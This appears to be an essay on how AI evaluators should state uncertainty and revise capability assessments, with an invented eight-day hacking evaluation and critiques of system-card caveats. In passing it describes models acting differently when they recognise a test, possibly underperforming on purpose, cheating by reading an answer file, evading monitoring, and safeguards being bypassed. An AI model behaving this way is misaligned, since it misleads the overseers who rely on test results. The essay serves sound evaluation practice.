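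WHO could only declare an international emergency or not declare one, which added to the delay. Several of the experts who met in January thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, although the panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. People hesitate to choose "yes" on weak evidence when the only alternative is "no". Developers can avoid this by preparing intermediate steps, such as releasing a model to a small group first, so that they have a clear response to a worrying but uncertain finding.

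### What haste and candour cost

In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (2018), Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues repeated the literature searches from 60 full reviews of medical treatments in 14 shortened ways. They then checked whether the studies each shortcut missed would have changed the review's conclusion. They judged some shortcuts acceptable for decision-makers who can accept less certainty and a small risk of reaching the opposite conclusion, but recommended the full search for anyone who needs high certainty.

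That study concerns reading papers, so its results don't carry over to testing models, but evaluators could copy its design. A team with a three-week window could write down and seal its conclusions after five days, then compare them with its final ones. After ten models, it would have a rough idea of how often five days of testing gives the wrong answer. This would also help answer UK AISI's open question of how often its quick automated tests miss what longer ones would find.

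Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, some with the uncertainty stated and some without. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and little or not at all when it was given as a numerical range.

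Those experiments measured trust at a single moment, but a provisional assessment also has to keep readers' trust when it is revised. Batteux and colleagues (2022) studied a similar situation with 328 British adults. Participants first read a government statement that was either certain or openly uncertain about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, and then read conflicting information. Trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had read the certain version, and their intention to get vaccinated also fell further. This is a modest effect from one online study, but it suggests that false certainty damages trust when the facts change. The participants were members of the public, and a release committee may react differently.

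Evaluators should therefore give a numerical range and warn readers that it may change. "Between 26% and 52%, and we expect to update this in March" should reduce readers' trust less than "there is some uncertainty about this result".

### How AI evaluators have revised their findings

AI evaluators often call their work preliminary. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their joint tests of OpenAI's o1, they described the results as a partial assessment at one point in time and warned that an updated version of the model might produce different findings. Readers can learn from such caveats that the findings may change, but they also need to know when to check for an update.

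On 31 January 2025, according to its *Evaluation reports* page, METR published an update to its preliminary work on o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was eight weeks after o1's release and more than three months after Claude's. METR staff had promised more detail after o1's launch in December 2024, including results on general autonomy and on a set of AI research tasks. METR again found no significant evidence of dangerous capabilities.

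The update gave readers far more to judge than a paragraph in a system card. But the o1 results still came from an early checkpoint, so they were weak evidence of what the released model could do. An update can report old tests more fully, add new tests or correct the analysis, and evaluators should say which of these it does. Otherwise, a reader who sees "updated in January" may assume that someone tested the current model in January.

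A year later METR published a different kind of revision, which the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* summarises. METR remeasured its time horizons with extra tasks and new software. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change compared with the original interval of under 2 hours to over 20. The revision mattered more for forecasts, because METR's estimate of how long horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons would grow 4.6 times in a year at the old rate and 6.9 times at the new one.

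Developers have begun to record changes too. OpenAI opened its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 with a change log and marked a later section on automated attacks "Added August 3, 2026". Dating the new text lets readers work out what the company published at launch.

Other changes are harder to trace. In the same card, OpenAI warns that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. A reader who finds two scores for GPT-5.5 in two system cards can't easily tell whether the model changed, the test changed or the difference is due to chance. Printing the old score next to the new one and explaining why they differ would solve this.

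OpenAI also lost a chance to check its own predictions. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content. It then changed its simulation method so much that, by its own account, it could not fairly compare the forecasts with what happened. The company plans to prioritize such checks in future system cards. It made new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, including about 8.6 breaches of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. An evaluator who improves a method should keep running the old one until the forecasts made with it can be checked.

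Testing of GPT-5.6 continued after launch. UK AISI had found ways to bypass the model's hacking safeguards in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks, but the card also reports that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Including that expectation beside a list of fixes is useful because readers can see which way the next revision will probably go.

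After its first Frontier Risk Report, METR argued that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model when it goes on sale. A periodic assessment includes models that the company uses only internally, and evaluators don't have to finish it before a launch date. But if assessments happen every six months, a model released just after one could be in use for nearly half a year before the next. Periodic assessments therefore work best alongside a short check at each release, which can be narrower because it builds on a recent full assessment.

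### What a revision plan should state

A revision plan fits in four lines at the end of an evaluator's report.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The day after which nobody should cite the null results as current | 60 days after release |
| Triggers | Events that will prompt an earlier revision, and which tests the evaluator will rerun | The developer lets customers fine-tune the model, so the evaluator reruns the three hardest tasks within ten working days |
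| Owner | The person or role responsible, with time and access already reserved | The lead evaluator, with four staff days and continued access to the version without refusals |
| Place of publication | One permanent page for every version, with the newest at the top | The original report's page, linked from the system card |

The expiry date should apply mainly to null results, since a valid success stays true of the version tested. A failure depends on the methods available at the time, and those improve while the model stays the same. An expired assessment may still be better than none, and marking the report "expired" while leaving it online avoids most of the risk that readers will throw away good evidence because of an arbitrary date. The developer can still describe the report as history, but can't present it as current.

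UK AISI has described the kinds of events that make good triggers. Some are changes by the developer, such as connecting the model to new tools, increasing how much text it can handle or opening it to fine-tuning. Others happen elsewhere, such as the release of better agent software or the discovery of a new way around safeguards. Evaluators can add a serious incident, a conflicting result from another evaluator and the failure of one of their own published predictions. Each trigger needs to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had occurred, so "significant new information" is too vague.

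Deciding in advance how to respond to each trigger matters as much as listing the triggers. WHO's quick-assessment algorithm for governments links each level of risk to predefined immediate actions, as the *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* explains. If the evaluator has to negotiate access and find staff after a trigger occurs, the revision may take longer than the original evaluation.

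The owner is the part of a revision plan most likely to fail in practice. By the time a revision is due, the evaluator will probably be testing another model, and the developer has little commercial reason to pay for work that may find problems in a product already on sale. The contract for the first evaluation should therefore also cover the revision, including the evaluator's access to the model and the developer's duty to report changes to it. If a newer model has replaced the old one by the expiry date, the evaluator can let the assessment lapse and record why in one sentence.

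Every version should stay available at the same address with a dated list of changes, because few people who read the original will see a correction published in a separate post. The list should also include reviews that changed nothing, with entries such as "checked on 3 March, no new evidence", so that readers know somebody looked.

### Where the comparison with outbreaks breaks down

New evidence about an outbreak arrives whether or not anyone plans a study. The Alpha estimate rose from 1.00 to 1.65 largely because more deaths had been recorded. But an AI evaluator gets no new evidence after the testing window closes unless someone pays for more runs. Developers receive new information every day from people using their models, but outside evaluators seldom see it. If developers shared even weekly counts of flagged incidents, outside evaluators would be in a position closer to that of a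 health agency.

Public Health England could also study a variant without anyone's permission, using the country's own tests and death records. An external evaluator needs the developer to grant access, and may need it again to revise the assessment. WHO's position in January 2020 was more like the evaluator's, because it relied on the Chinese authorities for most of its information. An organisation in that position has a motive to sound appreciative, which can look bad in hindsight, as WHO's use of "reassured" shows. Evaluators should keep any thanks for access separate from their findings.

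An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a virus doesn't change its behaviour because it is being studied. More data on the Delta variant steadily improved the estimates, but more runs of a test that the model recognises may only repeat the same misleading result. A plan for revising an AI assessment should therefore include new kinds of test as well as more runs of the old ones.

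The greatest difference is in what a revision can achieve. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can respond to a worse assessment by adding safeguards, limiting access or withdrawing the model. If it has published the weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own machines, it can't recall the copies, and people can remove their safeguards and train them further. A revised assessment can then only help others defend themselves, much as a health agency's does once a variant is circulating. A developer planning to publish weights should not rely on a provisional assessment for any danger it couldn't contain afterwards. It can release the model on its own servers first, wait for at least one revision, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

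## A sample statement from an eight-day evaluation

In this invented case, an external evaluator has eight working days to find out whether an unreleased model can break into company networks without human help. The developer supplies a near-final checkpoint. Before testing, the evaluator and developer agree to treat a 50% success rate on the evaluator's 40 simulated attacks as the level of concern.

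The evaluator runs each task three times, and the model succeeds in 11 of the 120 runs (9%). The evaluator then spends two days improving the prompts and tools on separate practice tasks, after which the model succeeds in 18 of 120 runs (15%). The score on the practice tasks is still rising when the work stops. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 120 runs give as much information as 60 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the 15% success rate is about 8% to 26%.

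The average doesn't show how many tasks the model can do. Eighteen successes could come from six tasks solved every time or from 18 tasks solved once each. Here, the model solved three tasks every time, two tasks twice and five tasks once, so it solved 10 of the 40 at least once.

### A summary that claims too much

> "The model lacks the ability to break into company networks. It solved only 15% of our tasks, well below the level of concern."

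The evaluator's own results contradict the first sentence, because the model broke into a simulated network 18 times. The second sentence confuses attempts with tasks. The model succeeded in 15% of attempts but solved 25% of the tasks at least once. The 25% figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry.

"The model" and "company networks" are also too broad for a test of one checkpoint on 40 simulations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

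### A summary that commits to nothing

> "The model showed some relevant abilities, but our results are preliminary and readers should interpret them with caution. We had limited time, and performance may differ in other settings. We cannot rule out greater capability, and more research would be valuable."

All of this would be just as true if the model had scored 2% or 80%. An executive who wants to release the model can read it as reassurance, while a worried colleague can read it as a warning.

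### A summary that a decision-maker can use

> 1. In eight working days with a near-final checkpoint, we found that the model succeeded in 15% of attempts at 40 simulated network attacks (18 of 120, 95% interval 8% to 26%). It solved 10 of the 40 tasks at least once.
> 2. We think it unlikely (about 25%, with individual estimates from 20% to 35%) that the released model would reach 50%, the level of concern we set before testing, if an attacker spent two months improving its performance.
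> 3. We have low confidence in this estimate. Two more weeks of testing could move it to 5% or to 60%.
> 4. The main reason we could be wrong is that two days of work raised the score from 9% to 15%, and performance on our practice tasks was still rising when we stopped.
> 5. We did not test the final version, attacks on networks with active defenders, how much the model helps a human attacker, or whether it was underperforming on purpose.
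> 6. We will rerun all 40 tasks on the released version within 30 days of release. Nobody should cite this assessment as current more than 60 days after release.

Line 1 gives the result and its interval, so a journalist who copies only that sentence will include both. The raw counts let other researchers recalculate the interval under different assumptions.

The 25% in line 2 is a judgement, but the evaluator can show where it came from. The score would have to rise by 35 points to reach 50%. The two days of work added about 3 points a day. At that pace, reaching 50% would take another 12 days, and an attacker could easily take that long. But the pace would probably slow, because evaluators tend to fix the easiest problems first.

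The final version might also be more capable than the checkpoint. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024 reports that a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 2.5% of professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%, or 1.6 and 2.9 times as many. Similar increases would take the invented model from 15% to between 24% and 44%, before any further elicitation.

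After seeing these figures, the three evaluation team members privately wrote down estimates of 20%, 25% and 35%. The report gives the middle estimate and the range. A reader who saw only a score of 15% and a threshold of 50% might think the danger was remote, but a 25% chance could justify stronger safeguards.

From line 3, the developer can see what it might gain by waiting.

Line 4 gives a single reason because readers would struggle to pick the most important one from a list of six. The other gaps go in line 5, which covers only threats a reader might reasonably assume the evaluator had tested. Details such as the token limit and who reviewed the text belong in the disclosure list.

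The dates in line 6 matter because published scores can change substantially. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), which covers the full o1 model, gave new hacking scores for o1-preview. OpenAI described the differences from the earlier card as slight and attributed them to an updated method, but the score on college-level challenges had gone from 0% to 25%. More recently, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the original runs.

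METR published a real summary with several of these features for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement for the threats it had studied, and gave a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also listed the assumptions behind its judgement, including that OpenAI had made no risk-relevant changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. If one of these turned out to be false, readers would know to reconsider the conclusion. METR could have improved the summary by putting a number on "low-risk".

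### If the score were 45%

Suppose the model had succeeded in 54 of the 120 runs, and its score was again still rising. The score would remain below the level of concern, and a developer could truthfully announce that. But the 95% interval would run from 33% to 58%, and six more successes would have brought the score to 50%. The first four lines would become:

> "The model succeeded in 45% of attempts (54 of 120, 95% interval 33% to 58%). We think it very likely (about 90%) that the released model would succeed in 50% of attempts, our level of concern, if an attacker spent two months improving its performance. We have moderate confidence in this 90% estimate, which would probably stay above 75% after two more weeks of testing. We could be wrong mainly because the model may already be close to its limit on these tasks."

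Confidence is higher at 45% than at 15%, even though the evaluator did the same amount of work, because new evidence would be less likely to change the estimate. At 45%, even a small improvement from better elicitation would be enough, while at 15% the answer depends on how much elicitation could improve the result. The developer should apply the stronger safeguards now, since further testing is unlikely to show that they are unnecessary.

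### If the model had cheated in a tenth of runs

Now suppose the model had 18 honest successes, as in the original case, but cheated in 12 other runs by reading a file that contained the answer. The evaluator had decided beforehand to count cheating as failure, so the headline score is still 15%. Line 1 needs an addition:

> "The model also cheated in 12 runs. Its score is 15% if we count these as failures, 17% if we exclude them and 25% if we count them as successes."

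All three scores are well below 50%, so the evaluator can keep 15% as the headline score. The evaluator should also report the cheating as a finding about the model's behaviour, because a company planning to give the model access to its systems would want to know about it.

The same 12 runs would matter much more for the model that scored 45%. It would score 45% if cheating counted as failure, 50% if those runs were excluded and 55% if cheating counted as success. Whether the model reached the level of concern would depend on the scoring rule, so the report should give all three figures without a headline number, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

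With only 18 apparent successes in the original case, someone can read every transcript to look for cheating the evaluator missed.

### Caveats that appear in every report

Line 4 is useful because, unlike many published caveats, it describes something that happened in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* warns that its capability results are a "lower bound", a phrase OpenAI later used for o3. OpenAI repeated the sentence almost word for word for GPT-5 and used it again for GPT-5.6. The GPT-6 Astra card changed only one word of the sentence, from a lower bound "for" capabilities to a lower bound "on" them.

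OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", while Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Both came with the same warning, so readers can't use it to judge how much ability either test missed. The cards for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 even introduce a second version of the warning with the words "As always".

A caveat that appears in every report is uninformative. Suppose half of all evaluations have poor elicitation. If evaluators warn about elicitation in every report, a reader who sees the warning should still put the chance of poor elicitation at 50%. If they include it in 90% of reports on evaluations with poor elicitation and 20% of reports on the rest, seeing it raises the chance to 82%, and not seeing it lowers the chance to 11%. Evaluators who use caveats selectively can therefore mislead readers by omitting one that applies.

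Stock caveats can also be wrong in a particular case. OpenAI's "lower bound" sentence introduces all of Astra's capability tests, including ExploitBench, a hacking test on which the model scored 100%. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the vulnerabilities during training, so the score can't be called a lower bound. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* also says that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". This probably means the highest score among the available settings, but readers could easily take it as a limit on what the model can do.

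Evaluators can check a caveat by asking whether they would have left it out if the evaluation had gone better. The table applies this question to real examples.

| Caveat | Would a better test have removed it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's scores are a "lower bound" | No, because more elicitation is always possible |
| OpenAI used no classified information in its nuclear tests of o1 and GPT-4.5 | Yes, if it had worked with the US Department of Energy |
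| METR couldn't put an upper limit on o1-preview because small changes to the scaffold had raised scores substantially and many remaining failures looked fixable | Yes, if scores had levelled off and the remaining failures had looked fundamental |
| UK AISI didn't complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent | Yes, if it had finished them |
| UK AISI had a "limited amount of testing time" with Astra | Perhaps, but readers can't tell how many days would have been enough |

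The nuclear caveat is nearly identical in the o1 and GPT-4.5 cards, but it passes the test because the limitation hadn't changed and OpenAI named the partner it would need to overcome it. A repeated caveat is therefore worth checking, but it isn't necessarily empty. If evaluators keep repeating a caveat about a problem they could fix, readers can fairly ask why they haven't fixed it.

A caveat is even more useful if it includes the size of the effect. On one test of practical biological knowledge, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted its refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes. The threshold was 80%, so readers can see that whether Astra reached it depends on how refusals are counted.

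General warnings may be worth keeping, because first-time readers of a system card might not know that test scores usually understate ability. Evaluators can put these warnings on one page, link to it from every report, and reserve the summary for problems specific to the test.

### Questions to ask about someone else's report

Several of these questions are adapted from items in the STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. The last reflects a warning in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

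- Which version of the model did the evaluator test, and how does it differ from the released one?
- What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the evaluator choose it before testing?
- How much effort went into getting the model's best performance, and was the score still rising at the end?
- Could cheating or leaked answers have made the score too high?
- Does each likelihood have a number, and does the report explain how easily new evidence could change it?
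- Which relevant threats did the evaluator leave out?
- Which caveats would have disappeared if the test had gone better?
- When will someone revise the assessment?
- Did the findings affect the decision to release the model?
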